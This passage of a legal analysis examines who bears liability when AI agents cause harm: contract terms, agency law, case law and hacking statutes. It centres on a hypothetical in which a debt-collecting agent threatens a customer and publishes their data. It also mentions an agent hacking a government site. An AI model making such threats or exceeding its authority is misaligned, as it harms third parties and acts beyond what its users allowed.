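The companies' usage rules add to the user's exposure. The user answers for what the agent does, so an act nobody ordered can put the user in breach of contract. Google forbids bullying, harassing or defaming others, OpenAI forbids violating anyone's rights, and Anthropic forbids violating legal rights, including privacy. The threats and the published data in the invoice case would probably break all three sets of rules. OpenAI also bars individual users from using output about someone in ways that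 could affect that person legally or materially, and even an ordinary demand for payment without threats arguably breaks that rule.

### Who covers whose losses

The contracts deal with money in two ways, through liability caps and through indemnities.

| Contract | What the user or customer must cover | What the company must cover | Cap on the company's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Businesses only: outsiders' claims related to their use | Nothing | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
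| OpenAI, business | Claims and legal costs that its use causes | Intellectual-property claims over output, for API and Enterprise customers | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic, consumer | Any loss or legal cost related to the user's use of the service or its actions | Nothing | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, commercial | Claims over its inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Intellectual-property claims over paid use and output | 12 months' fees, for both sides; indemnities are exempt |
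| Google, general | Businesses only: claims over unlawful use or breach of the terms | Nothing | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater; gross negligence and willful misconduct are exempt |
| Anysphere, individual | Claims over misuse, breach of the terms or the user's inputs | Nothing | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anysphere, business | Claims over its data, or over use that breaks the agreement | Intellectual-property claims over the product and its suggestions | 12 months' payments, for both sides; indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct are exempt |
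| MIT license | Nothing | Nothing | No liability at all |

Business customers get better terms than individuals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere promise to defend at least some of them against claims that the AI's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Anysphere also gives businesses a limited warranty that individuals don't get. At Anthropic and Anysphere, the liability cap for businesses is based on twelve months of fees instead of six.

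Anthropic requires a broader indemnity from individuals than from companies. A company on the commercial terms has to cover claims over its own inputs and over use that breaks Anthropic's rules. A person on a consumer plan has to cover any loss "arising out of or related to" their use of the service, including Anthropic's legal fees. OpenAI and Google ask only businesses for an indemnity.

None of the companies' indemnities would help in the invoice case, because threats and leaked personal data aren't intellectual-property claims. Even for copyright, OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features, altered the output or combined it with another company's product. It offers no indemnity for features in testing. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* require merchants to indemnify the company and cap the company's own liability at $1,000.

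### The invoice case, one contract at a time

Suppose the platform in the invoice case charges $20 a month and caps its liability at twelve months' fees. Cloudship, a small agent platform, has a cap of this kind in its *Terms of Service*. The customer sues the business over the threats and the published data and wins $40,000. The business then tries to recover that money from the platform, whose system prompt discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation. If the business wins, it gets 12 × $20 = $240 and must bear the other $39,760 itself.

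The business is far from certain to recover even the $240. It first has to prove that the platform broke a promise or was legally at fault, and a service sold "as is" comes with few promises. Most of these contracts also exclude indirect losses, and the platform would argue that a payment to the business's own customer is an indirect loss. Cloudship's terms also disclaim any responsibility for "actions taken by your agents".

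The real caps give similar results for a user who pays $20 a month:

| Cap | User for a year or more | User for two months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' fees or $100 (Anthropic consumer, Cursor individual) | $120 | $100 |
| 12 months' fees or $100 (OpenAI consumer) | $240 | $100 |
| 12 months' fees or $200 (Google) | $240 | $200 |
| 12 months' fees with no minimum (Anthropic commercial, Cloudship) | $240 | $40 |
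| No liability (MIT license) | $0 | $0 |

A cap of twelve months' fees would cover $40,000 only if a business paid more than $3,333 a month. Few people would go to court for $240, and users can't easily pool their claims, because OpenAI and Anysphere both bar class actions. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, but users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account and can still go to small-claims court. Anysphere requires users to bring claims under federal law within one year and claims under state law within two.

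The cap in the user's contract also protects the model provider. Suppose the platform pays the provider $500,000 a year for model access, and their contract caps liability at twelve months' fees. That cap would easily cover the customer's loss, but the platform has paid the business only $240, so it can claim only $240 from the provider.

Now suppose the customer sues the platform instead of the business. The customer never accepted the platform's terms, so the cap doesn't apply. The court orders the platform to pay $40,000, and the platform spends another $15,000 on lawyers. If the business has promised a broad indemnity, it may owe the platform the whole $55,000, even though the platform owes the business at most $240. The consumer caps limit only what the company providing the service owes, and Anthropic and Anysphere exempt indemnities from the caps in their business contracts.

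Indemnities can also undo a court's division of fault. In the earlier example, the court assigned $20,000 of the loss to the business, $12,000 to the platform and $8,000 to the provider. An API contract like Anthropic's may let the provider pass its $8,000 to the platform. The platform then passes that sum and its own $12,000 to the business, which ends up paying the full $40,000 and possibly the other two parties' legal bills. But if the business is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little, and the platform and provider must pay whatever the court ordered.

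The indemnity may not apply. Google's covers "unlawful use", and the business can argue that it used the agent lawfully and that the agent made the threats. The platform would answer that the business had agreed to be responsible for everything the agent did. A clause as broad as OpenAI's covers any outsider's claim related to a business's use of the service, so the platform does not need a finding that the business did anything wrong.

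The business's best reply is that the system prompt's line discouraging confirmation is evidence of the protected company's own negligence. US courts often read an indemnity narrowly when such negligence contributed to the loss. Anthropic's commercial terms remove the indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from the protected party's own fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, but they make no explicit exception for ordinary negligence.

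### What a contract cannot do

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the business, the platform and the model provider cannot use the cap, the arbitration clause or the disclaimers against the customer in the invoice case. The customer can sue any of them for the full $40,000, but whether the claim succeeds depends on other law, such as negligence and product liability. The terms mainly determine which of the three finally bears the loss.

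The companies let some outsiders benefit from their contracts. Anthropic's suppliers can rely on its disclaimers and liability caps against its users. OpenAI extends the same protection to its suppliers and affiliates, and Anysphere extends it to SpaceXAI. Injured third parties get no comparable benefit, and Google's terms expressly create no legal rights for other people or organizations.

The law also limits what a company can put in its terms. In the European Union, consumers are not bound by unfair contract terms that were not individually negotiated. California law governs the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google terms for US users, and it does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury to others. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would limit such waivers further. The companies apply their liability caps only as far as the law permits, so users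 have to find out for themselves what the law permits.

Terms can differ a lot between countries. In June 2026 ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a version of Google's terms in which Google promised to use "reasonable skill and care" and capped its liability at $500 or 125 percent of a year's fees. ConductAtlas described this version as an update, but Google's US terms of July 30 have neither feature, so ConductAtlas's software probably captured another country's version. If so, Google can run the same kind of service while promising more than it does in the US.

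Consumer protection may not cover the business in the invoice case. Anthropic's UK terms define a consumer as someone acting "wholly or mainly" outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A plumber chasing unpaid bills doesn't qualify, even if the plumber has no lawyer and pays the same subscription as a student.

These users also have little chance to bargain. Burgess remarks that people often accept terms "with only half a thought" long before anything goes wrong. The terms also change. ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification Obligation* notes five documented changes at OpenAI in 30 days. OpenAI promises individual users 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them. Anysphere's new terms bind individual users as soon as it posts them. It asks users to check the page periodically and treats continued use as acceptance.

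Switching to a competitor doesn't help users much either. Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI agents to owe their users duties of loyalty, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 19, 2026. It classified all four as shifting risk to the user without accepting any duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. The business agreements of OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, go further and expressly deny that the company is the customer's agent in the legal sense. The review covered only four products, but they include several of the best-known AI systems.

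ConductAtlas found clauses that make users indemnify the company on 71 of the 325 platforms it tracks, or 22 percent. Because the count is automated, a lawyer might well reach a different total. If it is right, most of these platforms have no such clause, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Anysphere all have one in some form.

### The companies' case for these terms

The companies have a serious argument for limiting their liability. A model provider handles too many jobs to inspect each one, while the user chooses the goal, grants the access and knows whether an invoice is really overdue. Burgess, who places most of the blame on whoever acts on an output, similarly argues that accepting the terms makes the user responsible for safe use and leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. A company that charges $240 a year also cannot take on unlimited losses for every customer,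 and Anthropic and Anysphere both tell users that they would not offer the service without these limits.

The argument about visibility is reasonable for the model provider but less persuasive for the platform. In the invoice case, the platform wrote the instruction not to ask for confirmation and its software handled the threatening email, while the business may have seen neither. A contract that makes the business review the agent's communications gives that job to the party least able to see them, since the product is built to avoid interrupting the business. Anysphere's rule for automatic code is easier to defend because the user has to turn on a clearly labeled feature.

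The companies also keep more control than the argument suggests. OpenAI can remove a custom version of ChatGPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. It may review or refuse an outside app but accepts no obligation to do so. Burgess still holds the makers partly responsible, since the agent, standing in for its designer, is supposed to protect the user from harm and fix any problems involving third parties. None of the contracts in the tables contains a promise to do that.

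Whether the price argument holds depends on how often agents cause serious losses. If one user in 100,000 caused a $40,000 loss each year, covering all of them would cost 40 cents per user. At one in 1,000 it would cost $40, or a sixth of the $240 subscription. At one in 100 it would cost $400, and the platform would have to raise its price or stop offering the service. These rates are invented. The companies can estimate the real ones much better than their users can, since they see many more agents at work.

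The copyright indemnities are the hardest part of the terms to reconcile with the lack of cover for harm done by agents. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend many business customers against infringement claims, even though a provider cannot check every output before a customer uses it. They manage the risk with conditions, such as requiring customers to leave the safety features on. The companies could argue that copyright problems often begin in the training data, which the provider chose, while an agent's harmful act also depends on the user's instructions and permissions. That is a good reason for more exclusions, but it doesn't explain why the companies offer no cover at all when an agent threatens someone even though its user followed every rule.

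Loyal Agents points out that a platform can accept limited duties toward its users even if its model provider accepts none. The platform in the invoice case could promise that its agent will always ask before publishing personal data, and agree to cover the loss if it doesn't. The platform controls that step and could test it before selling the agent. Loyal Agents found no such promise in the four sets of consumer terms it reviewed.

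## When courts hold a business to what its AI system says and does

The terms of service don't bind the customer in the invoice case, but to win a lawsuit the customer still needs a legal rule that makes someone responsible for an email no person wrote. In the United States, most of the rules that might apply come from negligence law and agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Lawyers call the person who acts the agent and the person they act for the principal. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in this legal sense.

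### Five routes from an act to a responsible party

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects US courts to fit AI agents into existing categories and not to treat them as legal persons, since software can't pay damages or appear in court. The main categories are these:

| Route | What the injured person has to show | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The principal allowed the act, expressly or by implication | The business told the agent to collect the money, but nobody told it to make threats |
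| Apparent authority | The principal's own conduct led an outsider to believe, reasonably, that the agent had authority | The emails came from the business's address and concerned real invoices |
| Ratification | The principal knew what had happened and accepted the benefit | The business reads the threats and keeps the money they brought in |
| Vicarious liability | Someone acting for the principal, usually an employee, did wrong in the course of the job | The business answers as if an employee had sent the threats |
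| Negligence | The defendant was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent | The business gave the agent publishing rights it did not need |

Express authority can come from a permission setting as well as a written instruction. Implied authority can arise when a user repeatedly lets an agent do the same kind of task without stepping in. A business that never opens its agent's log could therefore widen the agent's authority without deciding to. A login token is only limited proof of authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. The user's permission also doesn't settle whether an outside site has to let the agent in, which is the dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

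Apparent authority depends on what the outsider could see. Suppose the agent offers the customer 30 percent off for paying today, although the business has privately told it never to give discounts. The customer knows only that the offer came from the address that sends the invoices, and can probably hold the business to the offer. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, applies the same rule to some wrongs, such as defamation, that an agent commits while dealing with outsiders. The rule could cover the threats if the customer reasonably took them for the business's position.

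Ratification depends on what the principal does after learning what the agent did. In the gym case, Andrew told his agent to restore the stranger's place on the waitlist, which is the opposite of ratification. A business that read the threats and kept the payment without objecting would be in a much worse position.

Vicarious liability is the most valuable route for an injured person because the principal pays even if it chose and supervised the agent carefully. An employer can be liable even for an act it expressly forbade, if the employee was doing the job at the time. The business would reply that it rents the agent as a service, and that people who hire an independent contractor usually aren't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Courts face a similar dispute when one company rents out a crane with its operator and the operator injures someone. They ask who controlled the operator's work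 at that moment. That question has no clear answer for a hosted agent, because the business sets the goal and the platform controls much of how the agent pursues it.

### Contracts that no human reviewed

Contract law settled part of this problem a quarter of a century ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Section 14 has three rules:

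1. Two parties' electronic agents can form a contract with each other, even if no individual knew what the programs did or read the resulting terms.
2. A person and an electronic agent can form a contract, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that the program will then complete the sale.
3. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

So if a shopkeeper's agent orders 500 boxes from a supplier's sales software overnight, the shopkeeper can't avoid the contract just because both humans were asleep. A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, has a similar rule but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. When an agent exceeds its instructions, the parties would argue over that requirement. If the shopkeeper had asked for 50 boxes, the supplier would rely on apparent authority, and the shopkeeper would try to show that the supplier knew or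 should have known the order was a mistake.

The uniform act gives the shopkeeper little other help. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to correct it and the individual reports it promptly. This protects a person who types 500 instead of 50 into the supplier's website, but it doesn't clearly protect someone whose own software made the error.

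Section 14 also leaves open what counts as consent. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz ask whether a consumer has notice of a site's terms when only the consumer's agent "saw" them, and conclude that such questions are not yet settled. The answer may depend on the disclosures and confirmations built into the agent. An approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet gives the seller good evidence that the agent had authority and gives the user a chance to catch an error like the extra 450 boxes.

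### An airline, a recruiting vendor and a search engine

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes. In February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including fees and interest.

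The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from the chatbot. The award rested on negligent misrepresentation, not agency law. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) sees the decision as a potential precedent for a corporate duty of care. Formally, the precedent is weak because the tribunal's decisions do not bind any court.

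*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal trial court in California, concerns the vendor of a system rather than the business using it. Workday sells employers software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The legal agent under this theory is Workday itself, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, not its software. The judge stressed that Workday's tools allegedly took part in hiring decisions by rejecting some applicants and recommending others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. An AI agent that chooses how to collect a debt arguably also does more than follow instructions by rote.

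But that ruling only allowed Mobley to try to prove his case. In May 2025 the judge allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim together, again without finding that Workday had discriminated. The theory also relies on anti-discrimination statutes that define an employer to include its agents, and a customer suing over a threatening email has no such statute.

The third case is a German ruling, which the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), delivered on May 28, 2026. Schneier and others date it to June because the news broke then. In January, Google's autocomplete had suggested the German word for "scam" after a publisher's name. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary above the search results, which began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring people into unwanted subscriptions. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning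 about a different company, and the warning did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained in early February, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content and that users could check the links themselves. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it evaluated and combined the sources in new words and contained claims that none of them made. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google had to answer for the results. Whoever makes a statement is not excused because others could disprove it through further research. The court also worried that the publisher would be left unprotected, because it couldn't sue the linked websites over an accusation they had never made.

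Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the ruling against Google was an interim injunction. It orders Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Such an injunction requires no fault, whereas German law generally awards damages for this kind of injury only if the defendant was at least negligent. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, so the ruling was not final when reported. No result of an appeal has emerged.

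Four days later, a Berlin regional court reached a different result on a different legal question. A perfume brand had objected to Google's AI Overviews that pointed users to cheaper "scent twins". According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court found that Google was not itself using the trademarks, because the text closely followed the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The law firm does not think the two rulings necessarily conflict. In its reading, the further AI text departs from its sources and the more it evaluates or advises, the more likely a company is to be held responsible for it as its own text.

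None of these cases involves an agent configured by an ordinary user, and there were no reported decisions on one by early December 2026. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing law may offer no clear answer even for AI companies' own agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports similar doubts among experts, although the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules.

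The Air Canada decision applies more easily to the invoice case than the Munich one. Air Canada used a chatbot to deal with its customers, and the business used an agent in the same way, so the business can expect little sympathy if it blames the software. In the Munich case, Google was both model provider and platform, and the person searching controlled only the query. All three parties in the invoice case influenced the agent, so the reasoning that "only Google could influence it" does not fit any one of them.

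### Can software be an agent in the legal sense?

A serious objection to using agency law here at all is that software can't consent, owe a duty or pay damages. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship exists only if the agent consents to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Agents also owe duties of loyalty and care, and the principal can sue them for a breach. Vicarious liability is even harder to apply, because it makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee committed, and a business can't be liable on that basis if its program can't commit a wrong.

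The usual reply is that the law can treat the program as an instrument, so that whatever it does is the act of its user and no second person is needed. The Restatement's commentary describes computer programs as instruments of their users even when they malfunction unexpectedly. The drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act likewise called an electronic agent a tool. They also foresaw that programs might come to act autonomously, not just automatically, and left it to the courts to adapt.

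Treating an AI agent as a tool works well for contracts. If the agent's order counts as the business's order, nobody has to ask whether the software consented. It works less well for injuries, because a tool's owner is generally liable only for their own carelessness, while an employer is also liable for an employee's. A business that calls its agent a tool could therefore owe less than if it had hired a person to send the same emails.

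Schneier would close that gap by comparing the AI with the worker it replaces. A company that hires human writers is liable for errors in their summaries, and he sees no reason to excuse it when it uses AI instead. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing people with AI that is cheaper and free of liability. A court could apply this approach by asking whether the conduct would have been wrongful if an employee had done it, without deciding what an AI agent is. It would still have to decide whose employee the agent should be compared to. Schneier would choose the person or organization that deploys the agent. It is clear who that is for an airline's chatbot, but not for an agent that one company hosts and another configures.

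### Blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously. Tort law focuses on human acts and excuses defendants when an independent cause produced the harm, so a company might present its own AI as that cause, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

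The statute does not make anyone liable. The injured person still has to prove negligence or some other claim, and the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, where AB 316 now sits, preserves every other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Applied to the invoice case, it would sort the likely arguments like this:

| Argument | Who might make it | Under AB 316 |
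|---|---|---|
| The agent decided to make threats on its own | Any of the three | Barred as a defense |
| Nobody could have foreseen threats from these instructions | Business, platform or provider | Allowed, on foreseeability |
| The agent would have sent them even without our line in the prompt | Platform | Allowed, on causation |
| The business gave the agent access it did not need | Platform or provider | Allowed, on comparative fault |

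The first two arguments overlap. A good defense lawyer will argue that the agent's autonomy made the harm unforeseeable, and courts will have to decide how much of the barred defense to allow in that form. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. For a user-configured agent, its main effect may be to lead the three defendants to blame one another.

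Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, also rejects the autonomy argument. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, quotes him as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should answer for what he did.

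It is less obvious who that man is. Ferguson was answering a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website, so the natural candidate was OpenAI. With a user-configured agent, it could be the user, and Ferguson's record gives some support to that reading. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, arguing that Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would be deceiving people. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it did so because the complaint did not allege that Rytr had created deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive or that it had reason to know of its users' plans.

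Under that standard, the model provider in the invoice case looks fairly safe unless it knew that its model tended to threaten debtors. The platform is more exposed because it wrote one of the instructions. The business used the agent, but it told the agent to collect invoices, and the agent chose to make threats. A hammer doesn't choose how it is used, so the comparison fits an agent that carries out a harmful order much better than one that finds a harmful way to carry out an innocent order.

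Brinsa points out that Ferguson's view is also not law, and private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. Ferguson's view may still affect what companies do. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorized a task, with what permissions and within what limits.

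### When everyone took reasonable care

Courts judge negligence by what a careful person would have done. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz say a court might look for carelessness in how a business selected the vendor, tested the agent, monitored its output, kept a human involved and responded to incidents. They expect the standard to rise as industry practice matures, so a degree of autonomy that seems reasonable today may look careless in a few years.

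A business cannot easily excuse harm by saying it did not expect what its AI agent did. Blycha and colleagues agree with the scholars who ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. They argue that published reports of agents taking unauthorized and irreversible actions make an agent's unpredictability itself a foreseeable risk. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may be a first test for model providers. The state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

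But reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which omitting a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. When a precaution would only reduce the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability.

Suppose an invoice agent has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a $40,000 loss. Having an employee approve every email would cost $1,000 a year and cut the risk to 0.05 percent. The expected saving is only 0.0045 × $40,000 = $180 a year, so a business is not careless if it skips this step. Approving only what the agent publishes might cost $50 a year and halve the risk. That would save an expected 0.0025 × $40,000 = $100 a year, twice what it costs, so skipping it would be careless.

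If 10,000 businesses all adopt the cheaper step and their agents still cause harm at a rate of 0.25 percent, about 25 customers a year will lose $40,000 each, or $1 million in total. Every business has taken reasonable care, so if the platforms and providers have too, none of those customers can recover anything in negligence. The numbers are invented and juries rarely do such sums, but losses can go uncompensated in this way whenever some risk remains after everyone has taken all the precautions worth their cost. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from agents.

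Dividing control among three parties widens the gap. Each can weigh its own precautions only against the risks it can see, and the business can't see a line in the platform's prompt that makes "do not stop" dangerous. Strict liability would cover the remaining losses. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability as an open question, but warn that it could deter people from using agents at all if there is no practical way to manage and insure the exposure. That is a reason to develop insurance alongside the rule. But under negligence, the 25 customers carry the same risk without having chosen to use an agent.

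### Who would have to pay the customer

The customer's strongest claim is against the business. The business chose the agent, connected its email account and stood to gain from the payment, so a court that compared the agent with an employee would probably hold the business liable without asking whether it was careless. If the court required proof of negligence, the result would be less certain. Instructions like "Do not stop" are common, but giving the agent publishing rights it didn't need is harder to justify.

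The customer would argue that the platform was careless to discourage confirmation in a product that can email strangers and publish their data. The replays would support this argument, since removing the platform's line prevented 78 percent of the harmful runs. The customer could also argue, using the theory from *Mobley*, that the platform was the business's legal agent in collecting the debt. Legal agents are liable for their own wrongs even when they act for someone else, so both companies could then be liable. A contract that denies any agency relationship would not settle the question, because courts look at what the parties actually did.

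The claim against the model provider is the weakest of the three. The model broke the provider's published rules, which suggests that the provider had foreseen this kind of harm, but doesn't prove that it trained the model carelessly. If the provider tested the model thoroughly and the failure is rare, it has a good defense to a negligence claim. The customer's better argument may be that the model was a defective product, a theory that a federal court allowed to proceed against a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

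Both negligence claims may also fail because US courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, as opposed to injuries or damaged property. If the $40,000 consists of lost sales, the platform and the provider will say they owed the customer no duty to prevent it. The customer would then do better to sue over the publication itself, as an invasion of privacy or, if anything in it was false, as defamation. Those claims fit most naturally against whoever published the data, which points to the business because the agent posted it on the business's own website.

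## Who is accessing a website or system when an agent acts

The agent in the invoice case did its damage through the business's own email account and website. Many agents also use sites that belong to neither the platform nor the user, and some owners of those sites don't allow AI agents. Accessing a computer system against its owner's wishes can be a crime, so it matters who counts as accessing it. It could be the user who gave the order, the platform whose software carried it out, or the provider whose model chose what to click.

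The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Among other things, it punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access. Victims can also sue, though usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. California has its own, broader law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, in a dispute over online shopping.

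### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which works like this on Amazon's store:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find or buy something.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyze the screenshot and send back an instruction on how to navigate the site.
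4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instruction by sending a request to Amazon's servers.
5. Amazon's reply appears in the browser, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the visit without contacting Amazon's. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinctive "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser to the sites it visits. A distinctive string would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

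Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal and the California law. It complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without disclosing that it was an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms of service. On March 9, 2026, a federal trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whatever Amazon's customers had agreed to.

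That reasoning came from an older case about Power Ventures, whose website gathered people's social-media accounts in one place. Its users willingly shared their Facebook passwords. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop, but it carried on. In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that access after such a letter was unauthorized even though the users had consented. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban the visitor despite the friend's permission. No court had applied this rule to an AI agent before the Perplexity case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

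### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and overturned it on August 4, 2026. It held that Amazon would probably lose its CFAA claim because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the Assistant, "however advanced", as a tool. Perplexity could still be liable under that reading, because "whoever" includes companies and people are responsible for break-ins they commit with tools. The path of the requests cleared Perplexity. They went from the user's browser to Amazon, so the court treated the user as the visitor and the Assistant as a navigational aid. The court also stressed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and the servers'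 instructions (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

The court used the same fact to distinguish *Power Ventures*. In that case, the company had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the judges assumed with little discussion that it had accessed Facebook's servers. They considered only whether that access was authorized. In a 2022 case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a trial court found that a company did not access Facebook when its browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does much more than that extension, but neither company's servers contacted the site directly.

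The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. They feared that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an AI-assisted browser.

The ruling on California's law is less convincing. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that this law is broader than the CFAA. The court described it as covering a person "accessing or causing the access". Perplexity's servers send the browser instructions on where to go next, which looks a lot like causing access, but the court reached the same result as under the CFAA. California's courts make the final decision on what the state's law means and could disagree.

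### Amazon's refusal and the users' permission

Amazon's appeal brief called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Its strongest argument is that it had clearly refused Perplexity permission. Customers can decide what happens in their accounts, but Amazon owns the servers and has to deal with whatever software connects to them. If the customer's permission is enough, a site can't exclude a company it distrusts as long as one of that company's users has a password. Perplexity had also withheld the label that would have let Amazon enforce its refusal by technical means.

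Perplexity answered that an agent shopping for someone does the same thing as a person visiting the site with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). The comparison describes the connection to Amazon well but describes control poorly, since an ordinary browser doesn't choose which product to click on.

Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a separate brief with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and others. The best argument for their side is that if ignoring a website's refusal is enough to make a visit illegal, every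 company with a website can decide what counts as a crime on its site, and it might use that power against price-comparison tools and researchers as well as thieves.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, sees merit on both sides. He asks why the law shouldn't enforce a preference that Amazon had expressed so clearly, but expects that if it does, site owners will claim more than they need. The civil-liberties groups seem right about criminal law, where overreach can lead to a conviction. Their argument is weaker against a civil claim for breach of contract, which Amazon could still pursue.

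### What the ruling left open

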